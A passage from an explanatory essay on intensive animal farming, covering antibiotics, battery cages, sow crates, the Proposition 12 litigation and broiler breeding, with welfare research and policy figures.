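These changes seem to fit a single pattern. Illness and death had limited how bad conditions could get before keeping animals became unprofitable. Each invention let farmers profitably keep animals in worse conditions, and nobody had to want the animals to suffer. Vitamin D fits this pattern well. Chicks failed to grow without it but no longer needed sunlight once they were given it, and the people who discovered this were trying to prevent disease.

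Antibiotics explain the move indoors less well, as British pig farming shows. Some British farmers built large indoor piggeries in the 1920s and 1930s, well before penicillin was available, and had serious problems with disease. Sandy McGuckian, an Irish producer who turned to intensive fattening early, was losing 40 to 50% of his pigs by 1936. Vets traced much of the trouble to the buildings, which were freezing in winter and so humid in summer that moisture from urine and manure dripped from the roof. McGuckian moved the sows and piglets to insulated huts on pasture. He also rebuilt the fattening house with better ventilation, more space, outdoor yards and solid walls between the pens. After these changes, deaths fell by half.

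So farmers could keep many pigs indoors without antibiotics, at least some of the time. Disease could also push a farmer toward better conditions. It gave McGuckian a financial reason to provide the pigs with fresh air and room, and a cheap drug that kept them alive in the old building would have weakened that reason. Not every farmer necessarily took the cheaper course once drugs arrived. American farm advisers warned that antibiotics were no substitute for good management and worked best on clean, modern farms.

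Pigs also moved indoors unevenly. In *Rethinking the History of Modern Agriculture*, a study of British pig production from about 1910 to 1965, Woods disputes the usual picture of a one-way shift after the Second World War from small mixed farms to large intensive ones. Before the war, some farmers had moved pigs back outdoors for the animals' health and considered this the modern method. During the war, the British pig herd shrank by 65%, and most of the remaining pigs lived in back yards or on mixed farms, because people needed the grain that indoor pigs would have eaten.

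Government policy also encouraged intensification. American farm prices collapsed between the wars, and only very large or efficient farms stayed profitable. From 1933 the federal government paid farmers to slaughter animals and take land out of use, which encouraged them to produce more from the animals and land they had left. In 1942 Congress guaranteed prices for the rest of the war and two years afterward, so farmers could invest in new equipment with little fear of a crash. Average farm income per person nearly tripled between 1940 and 1945, from $706 to $2,063. Kirchhelle thinks American livestock farming would have continued to intensify even without antibiotics. British officials promoted the drugs partly because they expected them to reduce feed imports.

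Inventions explain why confinement became possible, and prices and policy explain much of why farmers chose it. Neither explanation requires farmers to have been cruel, and many were not indifferent either. Supporters of indoor pig-keeping claimed that pigs were healthier and more comfortable inside than outdoors, where they faced cold, worms and uncertain food. They were partly right about the dangers outdoors, but the first results indoors showed how wrong they could be about the pigs' health and comfort there. These farmers did give some thought to welfare, which weakens the comparison with an indifferent optimizer, though what they thought was good for the pigs was usually also what they hoped would be profitable.

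### Harrison and Brambell

For most of this period, few people outside farming knew how the new sheds worked. In Britain that changed in 1964, when Ruth Harrison published *Animal Machines*, a book about broiler sheds, battery cages and veal crates. Rachel Carson, who had recently warned about pesticides in *Silent Spring*, wrote the foreword. Harrison argued that the industry recognised cruelty only when it stopped being profitable. Farmers often replied that a miserable animal would not grow or lay well, so good output proved good welfare. By 1964 this was a weak defence, because vitamins, drugs and controlled lighting could keep output high in conditions that would once have ruined it.

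The public response was strong enough that the government appointed a committee under the zoologist F. W. Rogers Brambell, which reported in December 1965. The committee accepted that farm animals can suffer mentally as well as physically, and did not treat growth or egg production as enough to show that an animal was well. It recommended that every animal should at least have room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs. Many animals of the time lacked even that much room. Parliament responded in 1968 with a law against causing livestock unnecessary pain or distress, but did not ban cages or crates.

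### Antibiotics on farms today

Later restrictions on antibiotics came mainly from concern for human health, because heavy use on farms encourages bacteria that resist the drugs doctors need. Sweden banned antibiotic growth promoters in 1986 and the European Union in 2006. In January 2017, voluntary limits in the United States ended the use of "medically important" antibiotics, those that also matter in human medicine, to promote growth. Sales of these drugs for farm animals fell by a third in a year, according to *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table* (2026), an analysis of official data by the campaign group Farm Forward.

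American sales of antibiotics for livestock rose again between 2023 and 2024, by 16%, though they remained 27% below their 2015 peak, the FDA reports. The 2023 total was 6.1 million kilograms, according to CIDRAP's *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals*, so the 2024 total must be about 7.1 million. Pigs accounted for 43% of the 2024 total, cattle for 41%, turkeys for 11% and chickens for 4%, according to CIDRAP's *US sales of antibiotics for livestock climbed 16% last year*. Sales for chickens rose the fastest, by 79% in a year, as the campaign group EWG notes in *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications* (2026).

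The share for chickens is small partly because it counts only medically important drugs, which made up 56% of the antibiotics sold for American food animals in 2023. Much of the rest consists of ionophores, which control coccidiosis in poultry and which doctors do not prescribe. Sales also don't measure use exactly, since farmers may store the drugs they buy or never give them to their animals.

*European sales and use of antimicrobials for veterinary medicine* (European Medicines Agency, 2025) reports that EU sales of antimicrobials for food-producing animals came to 46.1 milligrams per kilogram of animal in 2024, up 5.1% from 2023. Sales in the reporting countries ranged from 1.8 to 112.9 milligrams per kilogram. Overall sales were 24.3% below their 2018 level, and the EU aims for a 50% cut by 2030. In *New data on antimicrobials sales and use in animals in the EU*, the agency warned that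 the decline of 2010 to 2022 may be slowing or reversing, but said that one year's figures could also reflect stockpiling or a disease outbreak.

About 86% of EU sales of livestock antibiotics were of products meant mainly for treating groups, such as powders for feed and solutions for drinking water. Group treatment can be a reasonable response to an outbreak, but farmers also use it to medicate animals that are not ill. *AMR Awareness Week*, an opinion article by Nunan (2026), argues that many European countries replaced growth promotion with preventive use after the 2006 ban on growth promoters, because the animals' living conditions had hardly changed. Preventive use remains legal in the United States. *Greens' petition targets livestock antibiotic use* (Wallace, 2026) reports that more than 60 organisations petitioned the FDA in June 2026 to end it for medically important drugs.

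Farmers can nonetheless manage with far smaller amounts of antibiotics than they once used. British sales rose 2% in 2025, to 15.9 milligrams per kilogram, but remained 56% below their 2014 level, according to EconoTimes' *UK Food-Producing Animal Antibiotic Sales Rise 2%, Still 56% Below 2014* (2026). British farmers achieved most of that reduction without moving their pigs and chickens back outdoors.

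## The laying hen in the battery cage

A battery cage is a small wire cage for several hens, with no nest, perch or litter. According to the Welfare Footprint Institute, most of the world's laying hens still lived in them in 2021, with less room than the Brambell committee had recommended in 1965.

### The cage in measurements

The institute says each hen usually has 430 to 450 square centimetres of space. Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare of laying hens on farm*, estimated how much space hens need for various movements. They wrote for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food and farm animals. The table compares their estimates with the minimums in a 1999 EU directive, as summarised in The Poultry Site's *Animal Welfare on the Farm* (2007).

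| Space | cm² per hen |
|---|---|
| Usual battery cage | 430–450 |
| EU minimum for battery cages from 2003 | 550 |
| Sheet of A4 paper, for comparison | 624 |
| EU minimum for "enriched" cages | 750 |
| Stretching a wing and leg | about 1,000 |
| Preening or dustbathing | about 1,100 |
| EU minimum in cage-free barns (nine hens per m²) | 1,111 |
| EFSA's recommended minimum (four hens per m²) | 2,500 |
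| Flapping the wings | up to 3,300 |

A hen in a shared cage can stretch while the others huddle, but she can't fully flap her wings. A cage for five hens, at 450 square centimetres each, would be too small for that even if she were alone in it.

An EU rule on battery cages, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, required cages to be 40 cm high over 65% of their area and at least 35 cm high everywhere. Nielsen and colleagues think an adult hen needs 55 cm to perform all her natural behaviour. The wire floor slopes so that the eggs roll out. The same rule limited the slope and required the floor to support each forward-facing claw.

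### From hatchery to slaughter

Half of the chicks that hatch are male, and instrumental preservation does not protect them because the egg industry has no use for them. They will never lay, and laying breeds grow too slowly to compete with broilers, so most hatcheries kill the males at about a day old. EU hatcheries kill roughly 330 million a year, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). Austria, France, Germany and Luxembourg have banned the practice. Hatcheries there test the sex of the embryo inside the egg and discard the males, or farmers raise the male chicks for meat.

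Many hatcheries trim the females' beaks because hens may peck one another's feathers and skin. A machine holds each chick by the head and directs infrared radiation at the tip of the beak, and the tip wears away or drops off within about two weeks. The older method, a blade heated to more than 650°C, could leave abnormal nerve growths, which researchers associate with chronic pain. They have not found these growths after infrared trimming, though the chicks eat less for the first few weeks. Nielsen and colleagues trace much of the pecking to frustrated foraging, in which a hen in barren housing, with nothing suitable to scratch and peck at, pecks her neighbours instead.

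Female chicks grow up without a mother, and those bound for cages often grow up in cages too. They move to the laying house at about 17 weeks and lay until they are 70 to 100 weeks old. Modern breeds lay about 320 eggs over 70 to 80 weeks, whereas hens in 1900 laid about 80 a year. When output falls, workers take the hens out of the cages and send them to slaughter. The Welfare Footprint Institute counts this removal and transport among the most serious welfare problems in the poultry industry.

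### What hens will work for

A hen that is about to lay looks for an enclosed place to do it. Cooper and Appleby (2003), in *The Value of Environmental Resources to Domestic Hens*, measured how much she wants one. They trained twelve hens to push at a locked door, fitted with a force sensor, that led to a pen with a nest box. The door opened after 10 newton-seconds of pushing, roughly a kilogram's weight applied for one second. Each hen took the test once a day, at 80, 60, 40 or 20 minutes before she was due to lay.

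To gauge how much the hens valued the nest, the researchers also shut them out of their home pen for up to four hours and measured how hard they worked to return. The pen held food, water, litter and a perch. Forty minutes before laying, the hens worked about as hard for the nest as they did for the home pen after four hours away. Twenty minutes before laying, they worked harder than in any other test. Four hours without food is only a mild fast, so the result does not show that a starving hen would choose a nest over food.

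Hens also work to reach perches. In another experiment, researchers found the heaviest door that each of eight hens could push open, then set the door at 25, 50, 75 and 100% of that limit at lights-off. The hens opened significantly heavier doors for a real perch than for a sham one that they could not use. *Quantifying the environmental requirements of layer hens by behavioural demand functions* (Matthews, Temple and Foster, 1994) found that hens worked as readily for peat litter as for food. LayWel, a project on hen welfare, reports that researchers disagree about which litter hens prefer.

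Outdoor space also seems to matter to hens. Mancinelli (2025) found that some hens pushed a 750-gram door to get outside, while none pushed 650 grams for feed. The average limit was 445 grams for both, so the difference was in how the hens responded as the door got heavier.

These experiments measure what a hen wants, which doesn't by itself show that she suffers when she can't have it. One doubt is whether a hen can miss a nest she has never seen. Appleby and Cooper (1995), in *Nesting behaviour of hens*, described this as a matter of some controversy. Dustbathing gives a partial answer. Hens without proper litter still go through the motions of a dustbath on bare wire, so the urge does not depend on having dust. If the same is true of nesting, a modern hen would be frustrated almost every day, because she lays that often.

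### Weak bones and broken keels

Bones weaken without exercise, and a caged hen cannot fly or jump. Nielsen and colleagues report that caged hens have weaker bones than hens in cage-free systems. *Understanding the Causes of Keel Bone Damage*, a review of the research, attributes 20 to 35% of deaths in battery cages to osteoporosis. Early exercise helps even hens that are later caged. Those reared in aviaries, cage-free houses that usually have several tiers, break fewer keel bones than those reared in cages.

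The keel is the ridge of the breastbone, where the flight muscles attach. *Radiographic examination of keel bone damage in living laying hens* reports that about 5.5% of hens have a broken keel when they start to lay, and that studies have found fractures in up to 97% near the end of the laying period. *Welfare issues and potential solutions for laying hens* reports that one survey of organic flocks found keel damage in 3 to 88% of birds, depending on the flock.

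Part of this variation comes from how fractures are detected. On farms, inspectors usually feel for a healed fracture with their fingers. In one test, experienced inspectors found only 37% of the fractures at the tail end of the keel, where most fractures occur. X-rays and dissection find many more, so older surveys probably underestimated the numbers, especially in cages, where fractures tend to be harder to feel.

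Cage-free hens have more room to move, which gives them more chances to injure themselves. In one study of aviaries, 9 to 20% of flights ended in a collision. *Keel Bone Damage in Commercial Laying Hen Hybrids* (Abdallah, Kursun and Baylan, 2025) concludes that cage-free hens are more likely to have keel damage, especially in aviaries with several tiers. A study with data from 2016 to 2019 found no significant difference between enriched cages and cage-free systems in the share of hens affected, though cage-free hens had more fractures each. Better layouts, with ramps between tiers, may have narrowed the gap.

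Heavy laying is a likely cause of keel fractures in every housing system. Collisions can't fully explain them, because caged hens rarely fall far or fly into anything. Eggshell takes a lot of calcium, and a hen who cannot replace it fast enough has less for her skeleton. Breeders have also selected for smaller birds that lay more. One research group found that fractures were more common in hens that started laying younger, laid heavier eggs at the start, and weighed less at the end. The group suggested that laying itself may strain the tip of the keel. *Shape and fractures of carina sterni in chicken genotypes* reports that fracture rates also differ hugely between Leghorns, a laying breed, and red junglefowl, the chicken's wild ancestor.

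Nielsen and colleagues think large eggs early in life are only "as likely as not" to cause fractures at the tail end of the keel. They also say that nobody knows how much these very common fractures affect welfare. Fractures elsewhere on the keel are clearly harmful. *The Influence of Keel Bone Damage on Welfare of Laying Hens* (Riber, Casey-Trott and Herskin, 2018) reports that hens with broken keels perch, use nests and move around differently, which suggests pain. About 80% of fractures heal within 35 days, but some never do.

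### Hours of pain in cages and aviaries

The Welfare Footprint Institute has estimated how much time an average hen spends at each of four levels of pain. *Improving hen welfare* lists how much less time a hen spends at each level in an aviary than in a battery cage, in hours and as a percentage. The approximate totals below follow from those two figures.

| Level of pain | Battery cage | Aviary | Reduction |
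|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying | 6,730 hours | 2,090 hours | 4,645 hours (69%) |
| Hurtful | 4,060 hours | 1,750 hours | 2,314 hours (57%) |
| Disabling | 430 hours | 155 hours | 275 hours (64%) |
| Excruciating | 180 seconds | 144 seconds | 36 seconds (20%) |

The hours in the cage column add up to more than a hen's waking time in the cage because the method counts overlapping problems separately.

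The Welfare Footprint Institute assumes that hens lay for 40 to 60 weeks. Its estimates cover broken keels, pecking injuries, removal for slaughter, the frustration of strong urges, and egg peritonitis, an abdominal disease that is the leading cause of death in modern laying breeds. The institute leaves out lesser problems and regards its estimates as minimums.

Most of the Disabling pain comes from broken keels and the lack of a nest. Aviaries are no better than cages for broken keels, so they reduce Disabling pain mainly by providing nests. If the lack of a nest causes Hurtful rather than Disabling pain, much of the 275-hour reduction belongs one level down. The experiments with doors make a high rating plausible, but they cannot determine the exact level. The rating matters less when aviaries are compared with enriched cages, which also have nests. In that comparison, an aviary spares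 a hen about 1,410 hours of Hurtful pain and 4,065 hours of Annoying pain, but little Disabling pain.

### The case for cages

The egg industry's main argument for cages is health. A wire floor separates hens from their droppings, and small groups limit the spread of infection, cannibalism and panic. In free-range flocks, hens sometimes pile on top of one another until some suffocate. One survey found this had happened at least occasionally in 56% of flocks. Another study put the prevalence of cannibalism at 8.8% in free-range systems and 2.5% in enriched cages. The prevalence of injurious pecking in general was 24% in free-range systems and 33% in the cages, though the caged hens were nine weeks older when the researchers checked.

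Hens also seemed less likely to die in cages. Weeks, Lambton and Williams (2016), in *Implications for Welfare, Productivity and Sustainability*, combined data on 3,851 flocks and found higher mortality in loose housing. Free-range flocks lost an average of 10% of their hens by 60 to 80 weeks of age, but losses in individual flocks ranged from 0 to 69.3%. This range suggests that management matters a great deal.

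*Laying hen mortality in different indoor housing systems* (Schuck-Paim, Negro-Calduch and Alonso, 2021) examined whether inexperience explained the higher mortality reported in aviaries. Farmers had spent decades refining cages, while many were new to aviaries. The study used records of 6,040 commercial flocks in 16 countries, with 176 million hens, and adjusted all death rates to 60 weeks of age. Mortality stayed flat in battery cages from 2000 onward, while in aviaries it fell by 0.35 to 0.65 percentage points a year. In the most recent data, average mortality was 3 to 5% in every system, with no significant difference between systems.

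The pattern also appears within single countries, so it is less likely to result from combining data from different places. Mortality in French and Dutch aviaries fell over time, while mortality in cages did not. In Norway, where beak trimming has been illegal since 1974, mortality in cage-free flocks fell from 10.3% in 2003 to 3.3% in 2010. Fifteen years after Switzerland banned battery cages, vaccination and hygiene had kept Swiss flocks mostly free of infectious diseases common elsewhere.

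Schuck-Paim and colleagues used the calendar year to represent experience, so better breeds or buildings could explain some of the fall in mortality. They had no data from China, India, Mexico or Brazil, and farmers may overlook dead birds in a large aviary. Two of the three researchers also developed the pain-hours method, so the two results are not fully independent. The study covered only indoor systems, whereas nearly three-quarters of the flocks in the 2016 analysis were free-range. The study is good evidence that aviaries need not have higher mortality than cages, but it doesn't show this for hens that go outdoors.

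Survival is a poor measure of welfare. A sick hen in a cage can reach food and water without walking, so she may live longer with her illness. In *The environmental cost of welfare-driven policy changes in UK egg production*, Martinic, Magrin and colleagues (2026) also expect that limits on cages would require more hens, so total deaths could rise even if the death rate does not.

### EFSA's conclusions in 2023

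EFSA's experts compared housing systems after the EU had banned battery cages, so the cages they assessed were the larger, enriched kind. They still concluded that hens should not live in cages. Three problems were highly relevant in cages and only slightly relevant elsewhere: hens could not move freely, forage and explore, or perform comfort behaviours such as dustbathing and stretching. These restrictions last as long as the hen is caged.

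The experts also considered ordinary cage-free barns inadequate. They recommended at most four hens per square metre, less than half the legal maximum for barns, along with dry litter, raised platforms and a covered veranda. They thought good management should make beak trimming unnecessary. Nielsen and colleagues were 66 to 100% certain that four hens per square metre would prevent several of the main problems if everything else in the barn met their standards.

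### Bans, pledges and the enriched cage

The EU's 1999 directive stopped farmers from installing new battery cages after 2002 and banned the remaining ones from 2012. Many farmers switched to enriched cages, which must provide 750 square centimetres per hen, a nest, litter and 15 cm of perch. Each hen gets about a third of a sheet of A4 more space than under the old legal minimum. The litter is usually inadequate, and dominant hens may keep others away from it. In 2025 enriched cages still held 135.2 million hens, or 34.5% of the EU flock, according to FarmingUK.

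In the United States, change has come through state laws and pressure on companies. Compassion in Food Business (2024) lists ten states that ban battery cages. Many food companies have pledged to buy only cage-free eggs, though The Humane League (2026), a campaign group, names some that have missed their deadlines. The cage-free share of American hens rose from 4% in 2010 to 12% in 2016 and nearly 24% in March 2020. The Humane League cites a projection that the share will pass half in 2027. China and Brazil had no specific welfare standards for laying hens as of 2024.

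European campaigners have sought a complete ban on cages for years. Their petition, End the Cage Age, gathered 1.4 million signatures, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose legislation. EFSA's *Alternatives to cages recommended to improve broiler and hen welfare* gave the expected date as the second half of 2023, but no proposal came. On 25 November 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had failed in its obligation by not updating its timetable (European Institute for Animal Law & Policy, *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform*, 2026), but the ruling does not itself ban cages.

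A draft law that had leaked earlier that month would require new or refurbished egg farms to be cage-free within a year of the law taking effect. Existing farms would have 12 years to convert, so if the law took effect in 2028, the last cages would go in 2040. Hatcheries would have five years to stop the routine killing of male chicks, or ten if they export chicks outside the EU. The draft also includes comparable welfare rules for imported poultry products.

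The Commission plans to present its proposal on 9 December 2026, and officials could still change the text before then. The proposal will then need further approval to become law. Britain is considering an earlier deadline, January 2032, for its enriched cages. The End the Cage Age coalition welcomed the EU draft but called 12 years "far too long". A hen spends at most about 83 weeks in the laying house, so a single cage could hold seven more flocks, one after another, in 12 years.

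## The breeding sow in the gestation crate

A gestation crate holds a single pregnant sow and separates her from other pigs. She can stand up and lie down in it but cannot turn round. *Welfare of pigs on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2022), another opinion written for EFSA, describes a metal stall about 2 metres long and 0.7 metres wide, or 0.6 metres in some older barns, with a trough at the front and a gate at the back. The floor is concrete, partly or wholly slatted, and farmers seldom add bedding.

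A sow's pregnancy lasts a little over 16 weeks, and in most of the world she spends nearly all of it in the crate. About a week before she gives birth, workers move her to a farrowing crate, a similar stall with room beside it for piglets, and she nurses them there for roughly four weeks. Workers usually inseminate her again four to seven days after they take the piglets away. A sow on such a farm can therefore spend almost her whole breeding life unable to turn around.

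### What the crate does for the farmer

Pigs are highly social, and sows that meet for the first time fight until they have established a hierarchy. They also fight over food. A crate prevents both kinds of fighting and lets the farmer give each sow a measured ration. *Management factors affecting gestating sows' welfare in group housing systems*, a review of the research, adds that crates are cheap to install, save labour, and make it easier to inseminate sows and notice sick ones. A typical crate also takes up less floor space, at 1.4 square metres compared with the EU standard of 2.25 per sow in medium-sized groups.

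Control over feeding matters because pregnant sows get much less feed than they would choose to eat. According to *Reproduction of group-housed sows*, another review, farmers cut feed for group-housed pregnant sows by up to 50%. In a group, a dominant sow can eat part of a weaker sow's share, which leaves the weaker sow even hungrier.

### Bar biting and hunger

Many crated sows repeatedly bite the bars or chew for long periods with nothing in their mouths (sham chewing). Researchers call repeated movements with no apparent purpose stereotypies, and usually take them as a sign of poor welfare. The crate may cause these behaviours, but crated sows are also hungry, and hunger could cause them too.

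One way to separate the two causes is to change the feed but not the housing. *Reproduction of group-housed sows* reports that sows in groups show fewer stereotypies around feeding times when they can eat as much as they like. They may then feed up to 13 times a day, perhaps much as wild pigs do. These sows were not in crates, so hunger must be able to cause some stereotypies without close confinement. Nielsen and colleagues likewise found hunger and stereotypies among pregnant sows in all three systems they compared: crates, indoor groups and outdoor paddocks.

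Confinement also seems to contribute. A sow about to give birth has a strong urge to build a nest. *Impact of Non-Confinement Accommodation on Farrowing Performance* (Glencorse, Plush and colleagues, 2019) notes that sows in farrowing crates often develop repetitive movements directed at the bars as they try to build one. Hunger is a poor explanation for behaviour that appears at that time. In pregnancy, hunger and confinement probably act together, because a hungry pig would normally search and root for food, and a crated one can do neither.

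Bar biting is therefore an imperfect measure of the harm the crate does. If a farmer opened the crates but kept the ration the same, the sows would still be hungry, and some would still chew on nothing.

### Weak bones, sores and fights

The physical effects are easier to attribute to confinement. *Management factors affecting gestating sows' welfare in group housing systems* links crates to lighter muscles, weaker bones, pressure sores and chronic disease. Muscle and bone waste without exercise, as they do in caged hens, and a heavy animal lying on bare concrete is likely to develop sores. The crate also gets tighter as the pregnant sow grows. *A Comparison of the Behavior, Physiology, and Offspring Resilience of Gestating Sows*, a trial of crated and group-housed sows, found that the crated sows stood more often. They also lay down less, but that difference was too small to rule out chance.

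Defenders of the crate reply that sows get injured in groups too. Bites and scratches are common when farmers mix unfamiliar animals, and lameness is a problem in groups as well. Much of the risk depends on how the group is run. In a static group, the sows stay together for the whole pregnancy and fight over rank only once. In a dynamic group, new sows arrive every week and others leave, so the fighting starts again each time. But dynamic groups are usually large enough for a weak sow to get out of the way.

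The feeding system can matter as much as the mixing. On some farms a machine drops the whole group's feed on one patch of floor, which causes intense competition. Electronic feeders admit one sow at a time and give each her own ration. But sows prefer to eat together, so those waiting outside may fight over who goes next.

The defenders also cite reviews in which sows in crates and sows in groups had similar productivity and stress hormone levels. If those findings hold, they count against the view that any group is better than any crate, but they are weaker evidence that the crate is harmless. In 1965 the Brambell committee declined to treat productivity as proof of welfare. Two sows can also have the same hormone level for different reasons, one because she cannot move and the other because her neighbours bully her. Many group pens are also poor places to live. Lagoda, O'Driscoll and colleagues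 (2023), in *Indicators of improved gestation housing of sows. Part I*, write that commercial housing for pregnant sows generally fails to meet their needs. The typical pen in their trial held 20 sows on slatted concrete, with two blocks of wood and two chains to occupy them.

Nielsen and colleagues dealt with the dispute by asking which problems a farmer could fix. Bedding and cleaner floors make a crate more comfortable to lie in, but a sow can walk or explore only outside it. A badly run group may well be worse for a timid sow than a crate, but Nielsen and colleagues concluded that farmers can reduce the harm from mixing sows at any stage of pregnancy by using special mixing pens, a better layout and better feeding.

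### The farrowing crate

The case for confinement is stronger once the piglets are born, because the sow can kill them by lying on them. Newborn piglets get cold easily and huddle against her for warmth, and underweight ones are the most likely to be too slow to escape. Breeding for larger litters has made this worse by producing more underweight piglets. The farrowing crate restricts the sow's movement, making her less likely to crush them. It also protects workers from aggressive sows. Its designers hoped to keep deaths before weaning as low as 10%.

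Glencorse and colleagues pooled 22 publications that compared farrowing crates with pens in which the sow could move about, though some of the pens confined her for a few days around the birth.

| | Farrowing crate | Farrowing pen |
|---|---|---|
| Litters studied | 2,182 | 2,203 |
| Piglets born alive per litter | 12.54 | 12.54 |
| Piglet deaths before weaning, average per trial | 102 | 123 |
| Piglets weaned per litter | 9.73 | 9.81 |

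A piglet's risk of dying was 14% higher in a pen than in a crate, after adjusting for differences between trials. This increase is relative, so if 10% of piglets died in crates, about 11.4% would die in pens, or roughly one more piglet for every six litters.

The number of piglets weaned per litter does not show this loss. Only half as many comparisons reported weaning as reported deaths, so the two sets of figures come from different mixes of trials. Also, 40% of the publications had fewer than 20 sows in each system, which makes it hard to tell a real difference from chance.

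Pens had more deaths in 56% of the published data, and crates had more in 40%. The lead researcher worked for SunPork, an Australian pork company, though the pooled figures come from trials in ten countries.

Confining the sow for only the first days after birth may save most of the piglets that would otherwise die in a pen. *Impact of Duration of Farrowing Crate Closure on Physical Indicators* reports a trial in which workers opened hinged crates four or seven days after birth. More piglets died when the crates were opened on day four than when they stayed shut, but opening them on day seven made no difference. Nielsen and colleagues also put the minimum period of confinement at seven days, with a range of 3.4 to 16. But Glencorse and colleagues found no clear advantage for pens with brief confinement over pens with none.

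The size of the pen may matter too. Nielsen and colleagues estimated that piglet deaths rise as the sow's space falls below 6.6 square metres, and that space beyond this saves no more piglets. In *Pen Versus Crate*, a trial in a tropical climate, the loose sows had only 3.25 square metres and lost more piglets than the crated sows. The extra deaths occurred only among the fattest sows' piglets, which gives farmers one reason to limit feed in pregnancy. On balance, Nielsen and colleagues favoured replacing farrowing crates with pens, but expected staff and animals on an average farm to need at least six months to adapt.

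### Bans in Europe

Britain banned gestation crates in 1999. An EU directive of 2001 limited them to the first four weeks of pregnancy, in new buildings from 2003 and on all farms from 2013. Some countries have set stricter limits, as Nielsen and colleagues describe.

| Country | Limit on gestation crates |
|---|---|
| Sweden | Only during insemination |
| Netherlands | Four days after insemination |
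| Austria | Ten days after insemination |
| Germany | Ban passed in 2020, mandatory from 2030 |
| Denmark | No crates between weaning and the next birth in buildings put up after 2015; all farms from 2035 |

The EU limit still allows a sow to be crated for about ten weeks in a cycle of about 21. A farmer may crate her from weaning until four weeks after insemination, and then put her in a farrowing crate from about a week before the birth until the piglets leave. The cage proposals that the European Commission plans to present in December 2026 could reduce this time.

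### Proposition 12 and the Supreme Court

Species Unite, a campaign group, lists eleven US states that have banned gestation crates, including Florida, Ohio and California. California's Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018, also bans the sale of pork, including pork from other states, if it comes from the offspring of sows kept where they cannot freely lie down, stand up, stretch their limbs or turn round. Each sow must have at least 24 square feet (2.2 square metres), and full enforcement began in January 2024, according to *Farm Bill looks to save California, and everyone else, from Prop 12*, a critical account from the Pacific Research Institute.

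According to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*, more than 7.5 million Californians, 63% of those voting, supported the measure. Few of them made money from breeding sows, and they stood to pay more for pork. Farmers had less reason to act. McGuckian improved his piggery in the 1930s because his pigs were dying, but a crated sow keeps producing piglets, so her condition costs the farmer little.

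California buys nearly all its pork from elsewhere, and the National Pork Producers Council sued, arguing that the law in effect regulated farms in other states. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the producers five to four. All nine justices rejected the claim that a state law is automatically invalid if it changes how people do business elsewhere. They disagreed about the producers' other claim, that the costs to interstate trade outweighed the benefits to Californians. Three of the five in the majority thought judges had no way to weigh money against a state's moral objection to cruelty. The court did not decide whether crates are cruel, and Congress remained free to override the state laws.

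### The attempts in Congress

Congress rejected such overrides in the farm bills of 2014 and 2018, as Center for Humane Economy's *China's Smithfield Foods Faces Steep Path in Trying to Overturn American Elections* recounts. The latest attempt is the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from applying their housing rules to meat from farms in other states. The industry's case is mainly about cost. In a letter to Congress quoted by Sentient, a news site, the producers' council and almost 400 other organisations put the increase in barn costs at 25 to 40% and the increase in operating costs per pig at 15%. In remarks carried by Senator Hyde-Smith's office, the council's president, Brenneman, denied that the bill was about welfare or gestation crates and said producers could not afford "to raise pigs 50 different ways".

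Farmers disagree about Proposition 12. Spotlight PA (2026) cites a US Department of Agriculture analysis that found 27% of hog farmers already complied with it, and quotes a Pennsylvania farmer who calls the dispute a "civil war". *If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market* (Moynihan, 2026) reports that Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who opposes the override, gets about 5% more for pigs he sells in California. The law has thus given some farmers a financial reason to defend it, though that premium would not cover the costs the industry claims.

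The House of Representatives voted 224 to 200 on 30 April 2026 to pass a farm bill containing the override. The Senate Agriculture Committee voted 12 to 11 on 16 September to approve its own version without the override (Amundson and Block, 2026). The committee's chairman, John Boozman, supports the override but told RFD-TV that no Democrat had come forward to back it (*Boozman Explains Why Prop 12 Was Left Out*). Senator Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, had withdrawn his support in June (Chipman, *Marshall pulls support for bill to end California's Prop 12*).

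Humane World for Animals declares the override defeated in *Major victory*, an undated announcement. On 30 November, however, Moynihan still described the two versions of the farm bill as unreconciled. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. The Senate planned to leave for its holiday break in mid-December, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

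## The fast-growing broiler chicken

Many of a broiler's worst problems come from its own genes. A sow let out of her crate can turn round at once, and a hen moved to an aviary can use a nest, but broilers usually aren't caged to begin with. They live loose on the floor of a shed with thousands of others.

In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta measured how much breeding has changed the broiler chicken. Canadian researchers had maintained one line of chickens from 1957 and another from 1978 without selecting for growth. Zuidhof's team raised 180 chicks from each line alongside 180 from the 2005 strain of the Ross 308, a commercial breed. All the birds could eat as much as they wanted of the same modern feed.

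| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Feed per kg of weight gained | Feed per kg of breast meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.9 kg | 28.2 kg |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 2.1 kg | 17.0 kg |
| 2005 (Ross 308) | 4,202 g | 1.9 kg | 9.4 kg |

Every bird had the same feed and housing, so the differences in weight must be almost entirely genetic. The savings in feed are a little exaggerated, because the 1957 birds scattered some of their feed. The main breast muscle's share of the carcass was also about 80% larger in the 2005 birds than in the 1957 birds. Feed is roughly two-thirds of the cost of producing a chicken, which explains why breeders pursued these changes and why chicken became so cheap.

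### From a contest to a pyramid

In the 1940s most American poultry farmers made their money from eggs, and the chickens they sold for meat were thin. The supermarket chain A&P wanted a meatier bird and persuaded the US Department of Agriculture to sponsor a national competition. According to McKenna's *Unbuilding the Chicken of Tomorrow*, about 1,500 breeders entered, and in March 1948 the forty finalists sent fertilised eggs to Delaware, where the organisers raised all the chicks under identical conditions for twelve weeks and two days. Charles Vantress of California won $5,000 with a cross between a Cornish and a New Hampshire Red, which put on weight fastest and reached three to four pounds. Henry Saglio came second overall but had the best carcasses. The two breeds that dominate the industry today are the Cobb 500, which descends from Vantress's birds, and the Ross 308, which descends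 from Saglio's.

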